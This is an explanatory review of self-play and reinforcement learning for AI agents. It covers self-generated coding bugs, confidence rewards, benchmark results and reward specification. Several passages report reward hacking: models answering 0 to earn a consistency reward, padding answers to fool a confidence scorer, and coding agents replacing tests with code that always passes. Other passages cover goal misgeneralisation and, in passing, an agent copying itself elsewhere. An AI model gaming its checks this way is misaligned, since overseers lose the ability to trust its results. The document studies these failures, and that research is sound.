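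A model with 32 billion parameters starts from a working copy of a project and plays two roles. In the first, it explores the code, finds out how to run the project's tests, breaks something, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the second, it receives the broken project and the original tests, and has to make all the tests pass. Nobody has to write a solution, because the project worked before the model broke it. Automatic checks confirm that enough tests fail after the damage and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The system also restores the test files before marking a repair and deletes the project's version history, so that the model can't rewrite the tests or look up the original code. It reuses failed repairs as new bugs to fix.

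The bug-writing role earns 1 − 1.8s when some repairs succeed and others fail, where s is the fraction that succeed. It earns −0.8 if every repair succeeds or every repair fails, and −1 for an invalid bug. The table compares this with Absolute Zero's rule and with the score p(1 − p) that Rutherford and colleagues proposed for game levels.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | p(1 − p) |
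|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Training raised the share of issues the model solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. The model consistently outperformed a copy trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests, even though both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and it never saw such descriptions during self-play.

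But the carefully shaped reward contributed almost nothing, since rewarding the bug-writing role simply for valid bugs worked nearly as well. The instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes, and the results were the worst of the three versions. The best version told the model either to delete large pieces of code or to undo changes that human developers had made. "No human data" here means only that no issues were written by humans, since the code, its tests and its history are all human work.

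*SWE-growth* (2026) returns to using more human help. The model that writes bugs first learns from issues that developers have resolved, and a frozen teacher model attempts each bug alongside the student. Like the ally in PAIRED, the teacher can show whether a bug the student fails to fix is hard or impossible.

### Confidence as a reward

Python can't check most of the questions that people ask. In *learning from internal feedback*, the model's own confidence takes the checker's place. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a quantity called self-certainty:

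self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, U gives them all the same probability, and KL measures how much the two differ. With only four possible tokens, equal probabilities score 0 bits, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.62, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.99. The score rises as the model becomes more certain, which reverses the curiosity reward. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so the method depends on models being surer of right answers than of wrong ones.

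Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using its own confidence as the training signal instead of the correct answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a copy trained with the answers. On a test of writing code, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the copy dropped to 8.5%. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school arithmetic. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, and much of the gain must come from learning to answer at all, because before training it responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense.

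The method fails if the scorer isn't updated during training. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to add an extra, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in the team's runs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) compared several internal signals and found that gains could turn into losses as training continued, and that models which had already learned to follow instructions tended to get worse.

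*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a related method that uses agreement instead of confidence. The model answers each question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. If the model answers 12 in 40% of attempts and 15 in 35%, and the right answer is 15, every update makes 12 more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training of this kind pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

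A model rewarded when its attempts agree can earn the reward even more easily by ignoring the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that did this after 846 training steps on science problems. For a question about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a question about a spinning wheel. Its attempts at each question all agreed, so it received the full reward.

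The questions that models write can be flawed, as can their answers. In R-Zero, one model writes questions for another model, the solver, without a checker like Python. According to *Questioning the Questions* (2026), some of these questions have missing conditions or contradict themselves, and R-Zero doesn't filter them out. The system in that paper first trains the solver to reject such questions. Another approach, *Co-rewarding* (2025), compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with plain majority voting. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still can't say in general when a model can be trained without checked answers.

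### New abilities or old ones

If confidence alone can raise test scores, RL may not teach a model much, and may only make it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining. The main evidence comes from *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RL with checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up or overtook them. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts before RL. After RL, it solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 96% to 50% with 64 attempts. The paper concludes that the original model's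 abilities limit what RL can produce.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested RL on problems that the original model couldn't solve at all. It used a family of programming puzzles, 742 for training and 100 for testing. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After RL in several stages, it solved all the test puzzles. A program can pass some of a puzzle's tests without solving it, so training in stages can reward these partial successes first. If only complete solutions earned a reward, a model that never solved a puzzle would never earn one.

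Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format. When training continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which starting a base model's answer with a word like "Alright" recovered much of the gain from RL.

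*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can give models new abilities, because making individual steps more reliable puts long solutions within reach. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a tester who allows 128 attempts will usually see only failures. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. Researchers could describe this same change as either a new ability or an improvement in ten old ones.

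Whether RL gives a model new abilities also seems to depend on the model's starting point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. A good proposer should therefore set its tasks there. However, Absolute Zero and self-play SWE-RL reported their main results from a single attempt per problem, so the scores can't show whether the models learned anything new.

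### Leaving out human text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question by training two networks from random weights. A *generator* writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a *learner* tries to predict the number sequences they print. The language can in principle express any computation, but the programs' length and running time are limited.

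The team rewards the generator for a sequence if learning from it would move the learner's weights in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Rewarding sequences that are hard to predict would bring back the noisy-TV problem. Random numbers push the weights in no consistent direction, so they get little reward, as do sequences the learner has already mastered. The generator soon found programs for doubling-type sequences and Fibonacci numbers. It found the Fibonacci numbers in 512 rounds, whereas drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000.

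The team then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, which it had never trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with more computing power, following the same kind of curve as ordinary pretraining. It also learned to reverse strings from a few examples, without changing its weights. Natural data had a small influence, because the team used test results on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

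These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at the size of current language models. Cowsik and colleagues separate patterns that recur everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one particular world. Self-play can find the patterns, but it can't learn facts such as the capital of France, even with more computing power. Training on artificial sentences from hand-written grammars worked better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

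### The checker

All of the successful self-play with code relies on a checker that somebody built, usually for another purpose. Python existed long before Absolute Zero, and programmers wrote test suites to protect their own work. Such a checker can mark millions of answers with little computation, and it applies the same standard throughout training, whereas a model's confidence changes as the model does. Answer keys are also easy to produce, since software can run a program to get its output or break working code whose correct version is already known. The rules of a game provide a similar check, but *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that questions in ordinary language have nothing comparable.

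The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* likewise found that apparently new abilities emerge most reliably when a program can check both the result and many separate steps of the task, and when the model's initial success rate is neither near zero nor near perfect.

Much of the work in 2026 therefore went into building checkable environments automatically. *SWE-Universe* (2026) turned more than 52,000 software projects into 807,693 tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026) created 32,112 tasks for ordinary computer use in 110 environments, many of them imitations of real web applications. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), Chae, Park and Ritter had language models copy real websites. An agent can then write its own tasks, such as placing an order, and a program checks the copy's internal records to see whether the order went through. The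 agent can also make mistakes there without harming a real business.

Generated environments need checking too. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by a language model could be completed. Automatic testing and repair raised this to 90.7%. Before the repairs, an agent could fail a task because a shop's checkout button didn't work, and still be penalized in training as if it had made a mistake.

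Checkable tasks can also be combined, as in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), which feeds the output of one task into another. If one program can check that a list is sorted and another can check the sum of its first three entries, together they can check a task that requires both. This multiplies the number of tasks, but only within areas that already have checkers.

Without an automatic way to check answers, a learned judge has to decide which ones are good. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trained a model this way, mainly to improve its conversation, and acknowledges that the judge's quality and existing human knowledge of the physical world limit how good the model can become. It suggests that AI systems could get past that limit by gaining bodies and collecting evidence for themselves.

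## The argument that this leads to general capability

The best-known case for general capability through experience is Silver and Sutton's essay, which depends on five claims:

1. Training on human data alone reaches a ceiling.
2. An agent that pursues even a simple goal in a rich enough world has to acquire broad abilities.
3. People can build such a world, or connect the agent to one.
4. What the agent learns there carries over to problems it hasn't met.
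5. The experience costs a bearable amount of money and time.

Silver's company plans to use no human data, so its approach depends on more than the first claim. Its agents also have to manage without the head start that human data gives.

### Human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They added that existing text does not contain theorems nobody has thought of. In their thought experiment, a system trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by running experiments and correcting their ideas, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to have to do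 the same.

The best evidence against them has since come from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some quantities are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently with ordinary arithmetic. Three independently written programs checked every step of Anthropic's proof, although Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that no full review by human mathematicians is on record. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. If these results hold up, models first trained to predict human text have gone beyond what people had written.

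Silver and Sutton can reply that they claimed only that imitating people won't reach superhuman intelligence "in isolation". Developers now also train language models by RL on problems with automatic checkers. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so the proof passes or fails whatever a human expert thinks of the approach. The proofs therefore fit the claim that experience takes a system further than imitation alone, but they count against the stronger claim that starting from human text holds a system back. Silver believes the stronger claim, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, which adds that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot from language models.

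The ceiling is more plausible in fields with nothing like Lean, such as marketing or medicine, where an expert often has to judge a plan before anyone tries it. But Silver and Sutton's remedy is to learn from grounded rewards, and a system can do that whether or not it began with human text.

### Simple goals and broad abilities

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argue that people needn't build perception, memory and planning into an agent one by one. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger, for example, must recognise good nuts, climb to them, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, and might do better if it understood the family's conversations well enough to predict the next mess.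 The 2025 essay says more cautiously that a simple goal in a complex environment "may often require a wide variety of skills".

The example shows that broad abilities would help the squirrel, but not that training will produce them. Bacteria live in the same world and have faced the same pressure to survive and reproduce for far longer, yet they thrive without planning. An RL agent also takes the easiest route to reward that it finds. The Atari agents that jumped back and forth over a skull did so even though they had a whole game to explore. XLand's agents learned nothing useful when the team removed both the early practice exercise and the task filter. A defender can answer that the goal must be one that no simple trick satisfies, but then somebody has to find such goals and arrange them in a learnable order. The agent's abilities would then depend less on the reward and more on how the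 world is designed.

Other critics object to expressing reward as a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising reward can produce intelligent behaviour but argue that agents need separate rewards for separate objectives. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum might want clean floors and a quiet flat, and score each cleaning plan separately on both.

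| Plan | Clean floors | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 | 0 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 10 |
| Clean for part of the morning | 4 | 4 |

The obvious single reward is a weighted sum, w × clean + (1 − w) × quiet. The plans then earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two earns at least 5, so the agent never chooses the morning plan, though many owners would. If the reward is instead the smaller of the two scores, the morning plan earns 4 and the others earn 0, so the agent chooses it. A single reward can therefore express this preference, but someone has to pick the formula before training, and an owner who later wants a different balance has to retrain the agent.

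*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues including Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, shows that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the present state and action. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms at random and sets the lamp there, and its owner will accept any policy that uses the same setting in both rooms. Each policy's return is the average of its rewards in the two rooms. The returns of "on in both" and "off in both" therefore add up to the same total as those of "on, off" and "off, on", because both sums contain the same four rewards. This means the two matching policies can't both have higher returns than the two mismatched ones. A Markov reward can express the task if the agent visits both rooms and remembers what it did in the first, since the reward can then be 1 for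 a match.

These objections concern whether a reward can express what people want, so they are serious for directing an agent. They weaken the claim about capability less, because an agent could become very capable while pursuing a reward that expresses its owner's wishes badly.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

*Reward is enough* argues that pursuing a goal would lead an agent to develop the abilities that goal requires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

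The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without a reward. The agent sees its whole state, the number of states is finite, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals such as "reach the dock, then the kitchen, then the hall". For every goal with up to n such parts, it must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

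where δ is the shortfall that the tester tolerates. An observer who sets the goals and watches the agent's choices can then work out the probability of each possible next state after any action, without looking inside the agent. The estimates become more accurate as δ gets smaller and n gets larger.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the vacuum often has to push a sticking door, which opens on 70% of pushes. It is told to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent chooses the direction more likely to succeed. When k is 6, there is a 65% chance that the door opens more than six times, so the agent turns right. When k is 7, there is a 62% chance that it opens at most seven times, so the agent turns left. An observer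 who sees the choice change between 6 and 7 can conclude that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

This supports only part of the argument for general capability. The theorem requires many goals with many parts, and the paper shows that an agent concerned only with its next step doesn't need a model of the odds at all. A vacuum with a single simple reward for dust in the kitchen can ignore the hall door, so the result supports training on a wide range of goals. The theorem doesn't cover how an agent acquires its model, which could come from experience, from human text or from a programmer. Its assumptions also don't hold in real homes, where a vacuum can't see what is behind a door. "Contain" means that the policy encodes the information, which may be spread through the network's weights rather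 than held in a separate part that the agent consults.

The agent only has to know how its training world works. If a door opens on 70% of pushes in the simulator but 20% in a real flat, an agent with a perfect model of the simulator will be wrong about the real door. So the argument holds only if the training world resembles the real one or the agent can quickly notice the difference.

### Building a rich world or reaching one

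Silver and Sutton wrote their essay together and have since founded companies that disagree on this point.

Ineffable Intelligence wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", in Silver's words. It plans to train in simulated worlds, using the methods that worked for DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn lists Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, among its cofounders. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes a first round of about $1 billion. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The evidence the company can point to is Silver's earlier work at DeepMind on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, the last of which learned to predict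 its games without being given their rules. All three programs played games with a clear score.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. That aim sounds much like Ineffable's, but Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. The world includes people, other AI systems and the agent itself, while a simulator has to fit on one company's computers. If they are right, an agent can never finish its model of the world and has to keep correcting it as long as it acts.

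The research behind Oak Lab is about that kind of learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than much simpler networks. A method called continual backpropagation prevented this by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values. Sutton says the ideas behind it will also cure *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The 2024 experiments mainly show that a network can keep learning, not that it can retain what it has learned.

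Supporters of simulation can answer that a simulator doesn't need to copy the whole world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A flight simulator, for example, doesn't need to model the passengers' conversations. But if the purpose is competence at nearly everything, the model can safely leave out very little.

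A simulator can teach an agent how to find things out. A robot vacuum that has practised in ten thousand simulated flats, where doors stick to different degrees, can learn to test an unfamiliar door before relying on it. Through similarly varied training, DeepMind's AdA agent learned to work out hidden rules by experimenting. But this training only prepares an agent for the kinds of variation that the designers included, as the XLand agents' trouble with chasms showed.

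The joint essay offers some support for both companies' approaches. It warns that an agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data, so a simulator would have to develop along with the agent. It proposes connecting agents to the world through software, so that they might operate a telescope, read environmental sensors or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. The real world is as rich an environment as one could want, but mistakes there have real consequences.

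### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March 2026, directly tests whether skills carry over. It consists of simple turn-based games on a grid, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and their movements, and people can solve all of them. The main scores come from unpublished games.

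The result depends partly on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. A provider adapter, which uses features of the developer's own system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's September scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores.

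| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapters matter so much because the games take many moves. OpenAI found in July that an earlier model's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted such settings if they weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. The standard scores are better for comparing companies, but the adapter scores seem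 more relevant to whether a system can master an unfamiliar game, since human players can remember their earlier thoughts.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The result is a world model that people can read, though the theorem doesn't guarantee a readable one.

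Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that a near-perfect score on the games doesn't prove general intelligence. Unlike most real tasks, the games are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and a player who has worked out the rules knows everything that matters.

Developers may also have trained for this type of game once its format was public. The Decoder considered this possibility for Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training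 on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If so, part of the gain comes from practice at this type of game and not from a general ability to learn. This evidence is from July, and the standard score has more than doubled since then.

All the models in the table began with human text, so they support the moderate proposal, in which RL builds on human data, but provide little evidence about the strict one. The prize competition, whose winning entries had to run offline, provides similar evidence. Tufa Labs won its ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. An earlier winning entry from the same team ran on Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images. Hand-made tools made the results worse.

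ARC-AGI-3 would nevertheless be a fair test for the strict proposal, because a player needs no English and no facts from books. An agent trained entirely in simulated worlds could take it on the same terms as Astra. The closest thing to such an attempt in the December results is a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch rather than from a pretrained model. It scored 35.69% on the older ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of static puzzles, though people had designed the type of puzzle. The best competition entry scored 91.25% on a different set of the same kind of puzzles.

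### Skills that don't carry over to hands

Transfer looks weaker when a model has to control a body. Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots better than its earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Anthropic also says that the model beat most purpose-built systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

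In an independent benchmark from November 2026, language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot navigated well but handled objects poorly. The company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to steer the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and were then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts with the dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. They moved boxes only by pressing them between the robot's palms.

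People often describe in words the plans needed to walk around a warehouse, but they rarely write down how hard to squeeze a wet plate, and a model trained only on text has no experience of one slipping. This difference is the best support in the recent results for Silver and Sutton's view that some knowledge has to come from acting in the world. Simulated practice can supply part of that knowledge if the simulator models contact and friction accurately. Better control software might also help, so missing experience may not explain all the failures.

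### Paying for the experience

Each XLand agent trained for 200 billion steps, which would take a single robot acting at the same pace about 845 years. DeepMind needed only weeks because XLand is simple enough to simulate very quickly. A richer simulator, with realistic water, cloth and people, needs more computation for the same amount of practice, so the third and fifth claims are in tension.

A thousand robots sharing their experience would collect those 200 billion steps in about ten months. But adding robots doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If an experiment takes a month, a hundred in sequence take more than eight years, however many laboratories are available. Silver and Sutton make this point about drug development, where a drug designed by an AI system still needs trials in patients. They list it among the safety benefits of learning from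 experience, because it "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. The same delays would also slow the progress in medicine and materials that Silver and Sutton promise.

This limit is much weaker in software and mathematics, where an agent can run a test or check a proof in seconds. General capability could therefore arrive unevenly, with agents advancing much further in fields where trying things is fast and cheap. The November proofs and the unloaded dishwasher look like an early example of this unevenness.

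Some of the cost comes from poor engineering that people can fix. In a Robocurve experiment, which Laurente-Ticong also covers, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average cost of $164.34 per attempt for AI processing. With better control tools, the same model succeeded in all 10, the average cost fell to $12.72, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

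A system that already has knowledge also needs less experience. Astra can use fewer actions than the median human because it starts each game with a lot of relevant knowledge, though running it through the benchmark on the standard harness still cost about $26,000. An agent that starts with no human data has to get that knowledge by acting, and can do so only as fast as its world allows. That was practical in Go because a computer can play millions of games a day. Ineffable is betting that someone can build worlds nearly as fast as Go and much closer to real life.

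## Giving such an agent a goal

If Ineffable's simulated worlds produce an agent that can learn almost anything, its owner will still have to get it to do something in particular. This could go wrong in several ways, each with a different remedy.

A robot vacuum illustrates three of the problems with giving such an agent a goal. People may write the reward badly, so that emptying the dustbin onto the carpet earns more reward than cleaning. The reward may be fine, but the agent may learn a goal that matched it only during training, such as going to the kitchen because the dust was always there. Or the agent may have practised without a goal, so its owner has to look for something useful among the skills it happened to pick up.

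### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

The dustbin trick is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. A robot that gets one point per gram of dust earns 40 points if it cleans the flat once and picks up 40 grams. If it empties its bin onto the floor and sweeps up the same 40 grams every ten minutes, it earns 1,920 points in an eight-hour night. The owner could subtract a point for every gram that leaves the bin. Emptying the bin would then gain nothing, but the robot could still earn points by knocking over a plant pot and sweeping up the soil.

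In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) mentions an agent that was supposed to follow the course in the boat-racing game Coast Runners but instead scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. A programming agent that earns points for passing tests can do something similar by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Better learning doesn't solve this problem, because a better learner is more likely to find such tricks.

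### When the agent learns a different goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. In the classic demonstration, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with software-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent kept its skill at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not teach the agent which goal was intended. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a designer can only do this after noticing that the two goals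 coincide.

One way to tell the two failures apart is to check how much reward the bad behaviour gets. The vacuum's reward function is at fault because it gives a lot of reward for emptying the bin, whereas the CoinRun agent got none for running past the coin. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking.

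Misgeneralisation is possible because an agent chooses actions by its value estimates, and the reward only corrects those estimates afterwards. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. An addictive drug would feel very good, so the brain's reward system would favour it, but many people expect it to ruin their lives and never try it. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with their estimates. We think this is admirable in people, but an engineer would object if an agent rewrote the reward function they had given it.

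In the discussion under his post, Byrnes argues that misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. A vacuum that goes to a clean kitchen gets no reward there, so its estimate of the kitchen's value falls. The CoinRun agent couldn't correct itself this way because the researchers tested it without further training. Byrnes makes an exception for actions that nobody can undo, such as an agent copying itself to another computer, and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. For example, a vacuum that once fell down a step in the hall may never go back, so it never learns that somebody has built a ramp. A commenter added that on very hard problems people won't be able to tell whether the agent did well, so the reward can't correct its mistakes. Byrnes agreed that no reward function for judging behaviour would stay reliable all the way to superintelligence.

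### When nobody stated a goal

A skill-discovery agent trains without a task reward, so it has none to game. Its owner has to search its skills for one that does the job, and the training objective rewards variety whether or not anyone wants the resulting behavior. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. A forward-backward model avoids the search by converting a written reward into a code that selects a policy, but someone has to write that reward, which makes specification gaming possible again.

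Several teams therefore steer the practice itself. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, started from METRA, which rewards an agent for travelling in the direction of its skill code. A simulated cheetah trained with METRA on exact joint positions rolled over more than half the time. When it trained on camera images, it flipped in over 70% of episodes. Flipping is a good way to cover ground, but it could wreck a real robot. Their method, FoG, multiplies the reward by a score:

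reward = f(s′) × METRA's reward

Here f(s′) is 1 if the agent's new state is acceptable and, in the paper's experiments, 0 if it isn't. So the agent gets the full reward for a step forward on its feet and no reward for the same step upside down.

Existing AI models supply the score. For the agent given exact joint positions, the team described the state to ChatGPT or Claude and asked for a short scoring function. One such function returned 0 whenever the angle of the cheetah's front tip passed 90 degrees. For camera images, they used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP compared each image with the phrases "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", and the closer phrase determined the score.

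With images, FoG's cheetah learned to run without flipping and covered about as much ground as METRA's. Other kinds of guidance did worse. With a hand-written score of running minus flipping, the cheetah barely learned to move. Training on the scores alone, without METRA's reward, also failed. The earlier method DoDont learns what is acceptable from recorded demonstrations, and its cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier meant to prevent this had the same kind of flaw as the CoinRun agent. It used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flipped ones, so it gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before.

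Hand-written scores did best when the task was to stay out of a forbidden area, where the rule is easy to state. FoG only learned to strongly prefer the permitted side. The images didn't show direction, so the team had to state the rule in terms of ground colour, with phrases like "ground is blue".

Hussonnois and colleagues steer with preferences instead. Their method, HaSD, repeatedly presents two clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. A network then learns a reward that explains the answers:

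chance of preferring clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the learned rewards added up over each clip. If they are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. The agent then trains on

reward = α × learned reward + skill-discovery reward

A larger α gives skills that fit the preferences better but vary less. The team also trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training.

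They tested the skills in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. A controller learned to reach random goals by picking skills, and received no information about the hazards. The table shows the share of goals reached and the average penalty for entering hazardous areas.

| Method | Guidance during practice | Goals reached | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD, a forerunner of METRA | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
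| HaSD | Preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | Preferences first, variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |

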